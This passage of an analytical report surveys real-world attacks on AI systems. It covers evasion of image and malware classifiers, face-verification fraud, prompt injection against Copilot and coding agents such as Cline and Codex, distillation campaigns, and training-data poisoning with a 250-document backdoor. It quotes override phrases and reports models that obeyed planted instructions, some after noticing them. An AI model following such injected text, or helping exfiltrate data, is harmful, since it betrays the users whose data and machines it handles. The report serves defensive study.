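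Police could find better evidence on a seized computer, such as attack software, a copy of the target model or a series of failed attempts. Advertisements for attack tools could also be evidence, since criminals advertise tools to one another. If calculated attacks on classifiers were widespread, some of this evidence would probably have surfaced by now. Widespread use is therefore unlikely, but this does not rule out careful use by a few skilled groups.

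### Distorted pictures in illicit advertising

The closest real-world parallel to the altered knife photograph comes from advertising for sexual services and pornography. In *Stealthy Porn*, Kan Yuan and colleagues (2019) searched 4,042,690 images from popular social media and found more than 4,000 that advertisers had altered to avoid detection of explicit content. Their search tool focused on the parts of each picture where the sexual content was least disguised, since advertisers had to leave some of it visible to customers.

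Human viewers could easily see the distortions and noise in these pictures, but the pictures still got past well-known detectors, including Google's Cloud Vision service and an open model from Yahoo. Yuan and colleagues describe real-world adversarial images as less optimal than those in the research literature but equally effective.

This is good evidence of manual evasion because the researchers had a large sample, showed that the alterations affected real classifiers, and connected many of the images to organised advertising campaigns. The images also support Spring and colleagues' objection that real attackers have no reason to keep changes small. Advertisers need customers to understand the image, and interested customers will tolerate a lot of noise.

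What happened on the social media sites themselves is less clear. A picture may remain online because it fooled the site's filter, because the filter did not check it, or because nobody had removed it yet. Tests against Google's and Yahoo's detectors show that the alterations can fool a detector, but they do not show which detector the advertisers were trying to evade.

### News articles inside malware

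Malware authors have long mixed ordinary text into their programs. In January 2020, the news site BleepingComputer reported that samples of TrickBot, malware that criminals used to steal banking details, contained text from news articles about US President Donald Trump's impeachment. The text did nothing when the program ran. It was probably meant to make the file look harmless to security software, including products that use machine learning.

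The method resembles Skylight's attack on Cylance's antivirus, in which text from a video game raised the scores of malicious files. Skylight had published its results about six months earlier, but TrickBot's developers did not necessarily copy the idea. Skylight's researchers chose their text for one product, whereas the articles copied from a news site suggest that TrickBot's developers were guessing more generally at what security software treats as normal.

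TrickBot was criminal malware with real victims, so it is stronger evidence of use than any laboratory test. It is harder to establish whether the added text fooled a model, because the text could also have helped the file get past an antivirus product in other ways. Any addition to a file changes its digital fingerprint, which is enough to defeat the simplest signatures. Criminals also commonly encrypt their programs, which makes the contents look random, and adding readable text can make them look less suspicious to conventional tools.

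An investigator could tell them apart by scoring the same file with and without the articles, changing nothing else. If a model's score moved from malicious to harmless, the text would have been enough to fool that model. The test would measure the text's effect, but it would not reveal what the developers intended. Without such a test, TrickBot is probably a case of manual evasion, with no sign of optimisation.

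### Face verification and the tax fraud in Shanghai

In 2021, Chinese state media reported that two people had deceived a government face verification system in Shanghai, in a scheme that began in 2018. They bought high-quality photographs and personal data of other people, and used software to turn the photographs into videos of the faces blinking and moving. They used a modified phone to feed the videos to the verification app in place of the camera's picture. They then registered a shell company and issued false tax invoices totaling about 500 million yuan, or $76 million.

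This is among the clearest cases of someone defeating a deployed AI system for profit, since it involved criminals, a real target and large sums of money. The face in the video belonged to the person whose identity the fraudsters were using, so a model that compared it with the official photograph would have been right to report a match. For that reason, it was not an adversarial example of the kind in the research literature.

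The system must also have had some check that a live person was in front of the camera, and that check failed. If the check counts as a model, the case can be called an evasion attack. But the attack relied mainly on substitution, because the attackers controlled the phone and replaced the camera's picture before any model received it. A better face recognition model would not have helped, though testing whether the phone was modified, or whether the picture came directly from its camera, might have.

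Conventional security therefore has more to detect here than in the case of the altered knife photograph, because the phone had unusual software on it, which an app can look for.

The authorities and the press, who gave this account, had reason to report the crime but not to publish a technical analysis. Their account is strong evidence of the fraud and the basic method, but weak on how the face verification software worked and how often the attackers failed before they succeeded.

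### Deepfakes since 2025

Software that produces a convincing moving face has become much easier to get since the Shanghai fraud. MITRE notes that generative AI has reduced the skill and effort needed and can now alter video in real time. It rates deepfake generation as "realized" and mentions ProKYC, a tool marketed for getting past the identity checks that banks and other financial companies run on new customers.

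A tool on sale is evidence that criminals expect buyers, but not of how often it works. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and a demonstration video may show only the successful attempt. Figures from companies that sell face verification need similar caution, because these companies can count only the attacks they detected, and a rising threat helps sell their product. The best evidence would be a bank's investigation that identified the accounts, the false videos and the checks that had accepted them.

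Many deepfake incidents do not involve a classifier. In May 2025 the FBI warned that scammers were imitating the voices of senior US officials. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists an incident from April 2026 in which scammers used an AI-generated voice to approach people who knew the Brazilian actress Drica Moraes. In both cases the scammers were trying to fool a person. The FBI's notice is a reliable source for its claim, and the OECD's list is a useful pointer to press reports.

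Attackers also attacked language models in the same period. The nuclear-weapon comment in the script used against a target in Ukraine was a real-world use of an adversarial technique, but its author only had to write it in plain language.

### Tyres on bombers

Armies have a stronger motive than most criminals to fool image classifiers, and the means to experiment. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Observers first suggested that the tyres might protect the aircraft against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation at a public event, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

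If that was the purpose, the tyres were a physical form of manual evasion, since a person looking at the picture could still see an aircraft. Moore was in a position to know how such models perform, but she did not publish a test, and her remark does not establish what the Russian air force intended. An inflatable or painted aircraft would be closer to substitution. Such decoys can fool human analysts as well as models, and armies used them long before machine learning.

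In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases, and footage shows tyres on some of the bombers they hit. Human pilots could steer the drones by video, so these hits do not show that the tyres were useless against a classifier. In July 2026 MITRE still graded physical countermeasures, a category that includes decoys, as "demonstrated".

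## How did prompt injection move from demonstration to live attacks?

The first public demonstrations of prompt injection date from September 2022. In February 2026, an attacker reportedly used it to get unwanted software onto programmers' computers.

### Demonstrations in 2022 and 2023

That September, the engineer Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text included an instruction to disregard the request and print a joke, which the model followed. The programmer Simon Willison soon proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. The security company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May.

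The first use against somebody else's product came within days. Remoteli.io, a website for people looking for remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Twitter users put new instructions in their posts and got the bot to claim responsibility for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They did it for fun, and the damage was mostly embarrassment. These were direct injections because the users addressed the bot themselves.

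Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They hid instructions in their own web page and opened it with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then tried to get the user to reveal their name. In test applications, they showed that injected text could make an email assistant forward the text to other people, remain in an assistant's memory, and reach a coding assistant through code comments.

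### Four stages between a planted text and a victim

An indirect injection has to get through four stages to do damage. Someone plants the text, an AI system reads it, the model follows the instruction, and a victim suffers harm. In the supplier website example, the false summary completes the third stage, and the harm comes only if the company buys unsafe parts.

Each stage of an attack needs different evidence. Anyone with a copy of the web can search for planted text, but normally only the operator of an AI system can tell whether the system read it and what the model did next. Evidence of harm has to come from a victim, who may not know that a model was involved. Published counts therefore mostly measure planted text, and they can be large even if no attack has caused harm.

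### EchoLeak and other flaws in products

Security researchers often take an attack through the first three stages in a test and then report it to the product's maker. They did this with Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 and with Slack's AI features in 2024. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Aim Security published the flaw in June 2025.

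The attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee did not have to open it or click on anything. The email contained instructions worded as if for the human recipient, with no mention of AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. The instructions made the model put some of that material into the web address of an image. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites but missed one format, so the employee's browser requested the image and passed the data to the attacker.

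Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had affected no customers. Microsoft ran both the email service and Copilot, so it could check this better than most companies, though it also had an interest in finding that no one was affected. Nobody has publicly reported a victim.

By 2026 many such reports concerned coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) covers work by Tenet Security on tricking these agents into running an attacker's code. *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (eWeek, 2026) covers a demonstration against Anthropic's Claude Code by 0DIN, a Mozilla programme. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a crafted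 project in Amazon's Kiro could leak data after a developer opened it and sent the agent a message. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text that could turn an agent's access to private data against its user. All four reports describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and none is evidence of an actual attack.

Like David C, Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, does not treat indirect injection as a problem a company can solve permanently.

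### What Google found on the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted text in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were articles explaining prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify each text by purpose and then reviewed the results by hand.

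Much of what remained was harmless. Some site owners wanted visiting AI assistants to change their tone, and others wanted them to add useful context to a summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that sends text forever, presumably to waste the resources of whoever sent them.

Google also found a few attempts to steal data, and some commands to delete all the files on a user's computer. It judged the deletion commands unlikely to work and thought most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. In 2025, researchers had published more advanced ways of extracting data, but Google found no significant use of them.

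Prompt injection cases that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. If Google counted pages, one site copying the same text onto hundreds of new pages could account for much of the rise. The figure is reasonable evidence of growing interest but a poor basis for a forecast.

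### Who plants the text, and what for

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Reviewers checked the 31,206 matches, handling similar ones in groups, and confirmed 15,387 as instructions to an AI system. The Common Crawl part contained 9,676 affected pages, or about 8 per million.

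The researchers sorted the texts by apparent purpose. A text could have more than one, so the rows add up to more than 15,387. A host is roughly a website.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by requesting nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
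| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

In the Common Crawl part, site operators had planted 81% of the texts, while comments and other contributions from visitors accounted for under 2%. Many of the operators seem to be defending their content against companies that scrape it. An owner who writes "do not train on this content" is using the same technique as an attacker, but for a purpose that many people would find legitimate.

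The texts were also repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of them. The most common was a request for random numbers. Another template, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 affected hosts. A single operator or one piece of shared server software could explain half of them.

About 70% of the texts were in places that browsers never display, such as the technical headers a server sends with each page. Most of the others were also invisible, for instance because the letters matched the background colour.

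Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow such texts. They picked 100 different ones, presented each affected page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given the page as plain text with all formatting removed. Plain text lacks the clues that a sentence was invisible to human readers. The company assistant also strips the formatting from the supplier's page before passing it to the model.

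The low rates for the other formats are partly misleading. When the models received a page's full code, more than a fifth of the trials ended in errors, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In six trials a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

Summarizing is also a mild test, because the models had no tools and could not have sent money or deleted files. A real agent may or may not have extra safeguards. A rate of 1.6% would still matter to an attacker whose page AI systems visit thousands of times.

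### What Unit 42 and Forcepoint add

Security companies have published individual cases in more detail. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Its author hid them in different ways, including white text, encoded text and a script that added the words only after the page had loaded. The author also labelled some of these methods in the code.

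The planted text was malicious, since its author wanted to get a scam past a reviewer. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an advertising checker in use, so the evidence shows only that the text was planted.

Unit 42 followed this in March 2026 with a report on twelve cases. In its data, 28.6% of injections were instructions to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% were instructions to destroy data. The web study found harmful commands in only 1% of texts (157 of 15,387), but the two samples are not directly comparable. Khodayari and colleagues searched a broad archive, whereas Unit 42 drew on its own security monitoring and gave no total. Unit 42's report also opens with a request that AI agents ignore its examples, so a simple search for text addressed to AI systems would find the report itself.

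Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten pages found by the security company Forcepoint and concludes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection across the web. One page contains instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. The exact amount and steps convinced Sewani that the page's author meant the payment to be carried out. The same site is among Unit 42's cases, so adding the two collections together would count it twice.

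Sewani documents no victim, and some of the ten look more like jokes or puzzles than crimes. Two site owners wanted AI systems to write a poem about corn or keep repeating the word "cows". A third page asks for a secret key but also tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition. Sewani suspects organised tooling because several sites share the same wording, but people copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern.

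All these searches rely on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and mostly cover public pages. They would miss an injection that arrives by email, one worded like a routine request, or one that a site shows only to AI agents. The EchoLeak attack used an email worded like a routine request.

### The attack on Cline

The clearest case of harm began on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, which Common Crawl's static pages barely represent. The code for Cline, a coding agent, is public there, and anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug. Cline's developers had set up Claude Code to sort new issues automatically. According to Willison (2026), it had permission to run commands and ran whenever any user opened an issue. The issue's title went straight into the model's prompt.

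Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that the model would carry out instructions placed in a title. The bot had narrow access, and Khan writes in *Clinejection* that the only secret directly exposed was the key for Anthropic's service. But automated jobs on GitHub can reuse files stored by earlier jobs, so an attacker who corrupted those files could reach the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions.

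An unknown attacker took this route, according to the AI Incident Database. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, the public library from which programmers install JavaScript software. This version also installed the AI agent OpenClaw without asking the user. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, it was online from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time.

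LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected people may be lower, because automated systems also download packages. Cline said that OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data. But people had received a program they had not agreed to, with full access to their computers, and the attacker could have used the same token to distribute password-stealing software.

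The injection was only the first step in the attack, but it let someone with no access to the project begin by opening an issue. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, the blog post behind LWN's item, lists five well-understood weaknesses in the attack chain. Narrower permissions for the bot would have stopped the attack even if the model still followed strangers' instructions.

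### Other attacks on coding agents and their add-ons

Several other incidents nearly caused harm, or caused it in a somewhat different way. In July 2025 an attacker inserted instructions for deleting files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds a coding agent to a program editor. Amazon said that a syntax error prevented the instructions from running and that no customer lost anything. If so, the instructions reached users' machines, but no model acted on them.

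A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools. The malware looked for coding agents on the victim's computer and prompted them to search for files containing secrets. The attackers obtained thousands of credentials. Whether this was prompt injection is debatable, because the malware was already running on the machine and used the agent much as it might have used a search program. To get in, the attackers had put commands in the title of a proposed code change. The Cline attack also used a title, but in the Nx case an ordinary command shell executed it, without a language model.

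Add-ons for agents often consist partly of written instructions, so they are an obvious place to plant malicious text. In February 2026, Koi Security reported 341 malicious "skills" for OpenClaw in a public collection. Many included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was really malware. A human user could fall for this as easily as an agent, so these cases mix prompt injection with ordinary fraud.

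Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that the security company Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file was named AGENTS.md, the name developers use for standing instructions to coding agents, and looked like dull engineering guidelines. It contained an instruction for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but websites can save files to the Downloads folder without a click, and Codex trusts that folder once the user has worked in it.

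In Forever's tests, Codex installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. Codex also changed settings that applied to every later session on the computer. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool and had to write a different file, disguised as a small change to a company's network settings, which worked about half the time. That file gave them the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. Forever sells protection against such attacks, and the percentages come from its own tests, but the file on the customer's computer was not part of a test.

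An attacker can compromise an AI tool without using prompt injection to manipulate a model. In October 2026 an attacker placed a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, and up to 5,000 users received it. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the attack to an exposed access key and the passwords it led to.

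### How long each technique took to reach use

Researchers had demonstrated two of the techniques earlier. In September 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could put lasting instructions into ChatGPT's memory. In March 2025, the company Pillar Security showed that attackers could hide instructions in the rule files that coding agents read.

Companies have since used the memory technique for advertising. In February 2026 Microsoft reported "Summarize with AI" buttons on business websites that also sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. More damaging uses seem to be rare. An expert quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* says that so far, mainly researchers have demonstrated the method.

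| Technique | Public demonstration | Reported use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | September 2022 | Pranks on Remoteli.io's bot, September 2022 | Days |
| Text planted in web pages | February 2023 | Thousands of pages by October 2024 | At most 20 months |
| Instructions stored in memory | September 2024 | Promotional buttons, February 2026 | 17 months |
| Files that instruct coding agents | March 2025 | File aimed at Codex, October 2026 | 19 months |
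| EchoLeak | June 2025 | None known | |
| Injection into Cline's issue bot | 9 February 2026 | Unauthorised release, 17 February 2026 | 8 days |

The date for web pages comes from the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of websites. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the affected pages from October 2025 there and found that 5,672 had already contained an injection a year earlier. The other dates are when reports were published, so the first use may have been earlier. Three years passed between the first paper on indirect injection and the harm at Cline.

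Cline is the exception, with eight days between Khan's public disclosure and the unauthorised release, according to Machine Herald's *Prompt Injection in AI Issue Triage Bot* (2026), an article written by a language model. The attacker must have stolen the token before the release, so the interval between disclosure and attack was shorter, and the theft may even have come before the disclosure. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker copied the issue title from Khan's public demonstration. That demonstration gave an attacker a named target and a text to copy, whereas Greshake and colleagues had shown that a whole class of products was weak.

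### Why words are easier to use than pixels or bytes

An attacker can write a prompt injection as an ordinary sentence, without the calculation needed to fool the marketplace's image filter or Gmail's file-type model. The attacker can also try the same sentence unchanged on many products, because its effect depends on its meaning rather than on one model's exact weights.

Sewani notes that one of the most common ways to hide the sentence, making the text tiny and nearly transparent, takes no technical skill. In Unit 42's data, 85.2% of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards were forms of social engineering that fraudsters already use on people, such as posing as an administrator or presenting the request as a compliance test.

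Well-defended products are harder to attack. EchoLeak had to get past several separate protections, and Codex tends to refuse a short request to install a package, so the attacker buried the request in a long, boring document. In the web study, the small models obeyed planted text in 4.2% of trials and the commercial ones in 0.6%. The crude sentences that make up most of the web counts will probably fail against the best models, and an attacker who wants more has to know the product or copy from someone who does. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks, which could spare their users some of that work.

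## Have attackers copied models or poisoned training data in practice?

Researchers can find planted prompt injections in public web archives, but evidence of model extraction is mostly in the private records of the company that runs the model. In 2026 Google and Anthropic published some of what their records contained, and Anthropic described copying campaigns of many millions of queries. There is less evidence that attackers have poisoned training data in practice.

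### How answers become a copy

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models that they had set up on the paid online services of Amazon and BigML. In the toy spam filter, an attacker can do this by first sending an email whose only feature is the word "winner". The filter returns a score of 0.88, and reversing its formula gives the weight of that word, s = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Two more emails reveal the other two weights. Many real models also add a constant, so copying such a model with n weights takes n + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and about 70 seconds to copy a model on Amazon's service that read handwritten digits.

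A neural network has too many parameters for this calculation, so attackers usually train a substitute on the target's outputs, as the competitor did to copy the used-car website's price model. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, almost half of them about image classifiers. The attacker's inputs don't have to resemble the target's training data. Some attacks use unrelated pictures, and others use no real pictures.

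Whether a copy is good depends on its purpose. Suppose the marketplace's knife filter classifies 90 of 100 test photographs correctly, and a copy also gets 90 right, with its ten mistakes on different photographs. Both have 90% accuracy, but the copy's fidelity, the share of photographs on which the two models agree, is only 80%. A competitor who wants to sell a similar filter needs accuracy, while someone preparing an evasion attack cares more about transferability, which is how often adversarial examples that fool the copy also fool the original.

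Developers legitimately use much the same method, called distillation, to train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". They usually own the teacher and have its parameters and training data. But Oliynyk and colleagues point out that some versions need only the teacher's output, so they also work on a competitor's model.

The answers most useful for copying a language model include its reasoning, the intermediate text it writes before it answers. A student model can learn much more from every step of a solution to a mathematics problem than from the answer alone. Google and Anthropic therefore normally show users a summary of the reasoning, and many of the reported campaigns tried to obtain the full text.

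### Google's and Anthropic's accusations

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported frequent attempts to copy Google's Gemini models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. The range of questions suggested that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed the attempts it had seen to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any.

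Later that month, Anthropic named three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and accused them of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In September, it extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

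| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
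| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

Outsiders can't check these counts, and it isn't always clear how they relate to each other. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps the one in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

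Anthropic also said that Alibaba had trained three generations of its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning, and that Zhipu had used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected. One company, which Anthropic did not identify, tested more than 12,000 requests, each designed to extract the reasoning in a different way. Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

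In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It covers five of the same companies and a sixth, StepFun. The agencies say that the campaigns began by late 2024 and also targeted OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

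Some details in the warning are inconsistent. NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two of its own models, including R1. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version, but then the stated period is wrong. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download and run. Moonshot would not have needed an OpenAI account, fraudulent or otherwise, to use that model's answers.

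### Why each query looks like normal use

In Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt it saw, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to back its conclusions with complete reasoning. A bank employee could plausibly write the same thing. Anthropic considered such prompts suspicious because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

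Some of the queries really were ordinary questions. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Inspecting those requests could not have revealed the extraction campaign, because the customers who wrote them only wanted help with their work.

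Other accounts sent far more requests. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A person would type far fewer, but a legitimate company's coding agent could send as many.

Anthropic found the February campaigns mainly by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised requests and shared payment methods. Anthropic used technical details of the requests to identify particular DeepSeek researchers, and matched such details to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. For some of the campaigns, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

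A provider may not be able to tell from an account alone who is behind it. The companies mostly bought access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had linked to Alibaba. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors instead of querying Claude itself.

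### What the accused companies and China's government replied

The three companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. After the US agencies' warning in September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

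China's Ministry of Commerce replied within a day. It said the accusations had no basis in evidence or law and called distillation a neutral technique used across the industry, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard, because US developers had disclosed using the technique on Chinese models. The reply defends distillation in general but does not address the claims about stolen payment cards and false identities.

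In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to original changes in the model's architecture, according to the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's claim could be true even if it also trained the model on Claude's answers, since architecture and training data both affect performance.

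Some evidence comes from neither side. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that Chinese companies and universities widely used answers from US models to train smaller domestic ones. The findings make it more plausible that the companies wanted Claude's answers, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts or its claims about particular accounts. One source in The Business Times said better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. That would suggest Z.ai depended on distillation, though the source is anonymous and new US limits on computing power threatened further delays.

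These accounts show that companies collected answers, but none includes a measurement of how closely the resulting models resemble Claude. According to The Straits Times, distillation cannot reproduce all the abilities of a leading model, though it can preserve selected skills in a smaller one.

### An attack or a breach of terms?

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls model extraction a form of intellectual property theft, but writes that it does not usually threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services for ordinary users. Oliynyk and colleagues classify it as an attack on a model's confidentiality. These views are compatible because users' data can stay private and the service can keep working while the owner loses control of abilities that were expensive to develop.

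The legal position depends on how the copier got the model's answers. Paying for them with a stolen card is fraud. Someone who pays honestly and then trains a rival model on the answers breaks the contract if the terms forbid it, but The Straits Times notes that this practice, called distillation, is not itself illegal. A company that buys transcripts from a reseller may have no contract with the model's owner. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as alleging violations of "corporate law", but the rules Anthropic cited were its own terms of service and regional restrictions.

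Intellectual property law doesn't settle the matter either. US copyright protects only works with a human author, so a model's answers may not qualify. US trade secret law allows reverse engineering but forbids obtaining a secret through misrepresentation, so the false identities matter. Chinese officials told their US counterparts in July 2026 that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft, according to a US official, but made no firm commitment.

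If even part of Anthropic's account is right, people are using extraction outside research, whatever a court might decide. Researchers produced most of the earlier examples, such as the copy of Proofpoint's email filter.

### Poisoning Gmail's filter and Tay

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's filter on a large scale. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. NIST's taxonomy gives a somewhat earlier date, about 2016.

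Spammers needed so many emails because they had to offset the ones the filter had already learned from. Suppose a filter has seen the word "winner" in 2,000 emails, of which 1,800 were spam. If spammers get another 1,600 emails containing it labelled legitimate, the word will have appeared in 1,800 spam and 1,800 legitimate emails, and it no longer helps the filter. For a word seen in 2 million emails in the same proportions, they would need 1.6 million false labels.

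Google could observe the reports directly, so Bursztein's account is good evidence that real attackers attempted poisoning. It doesn't establish how much spam reached users as a result.

The case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is less clear. Users got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. MITRE lists the case as poisoning because, in its view, Tay learned from the abusive conversations. But Tay posted some of the worst messages when users told it to repeat their words, which required no learning. Microsoft did not publish enough technical detail to show how many of the other posts resulted from learning.

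### An experiment with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a few malicious documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model, even though the model learns from a huge amount of text. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a rare trigger phrase and then gibberish. They counted the backdoor as working if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

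The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. If the attack's success had depended on the proportion of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the effect of 250 on the smallest.

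The trigger phrase hardly appears in ordinary training data, so adding more of that data provides almost no examples that contradict the attacker's. With the word "winner", by contrast, the false labels have to outweigh many correct ones.

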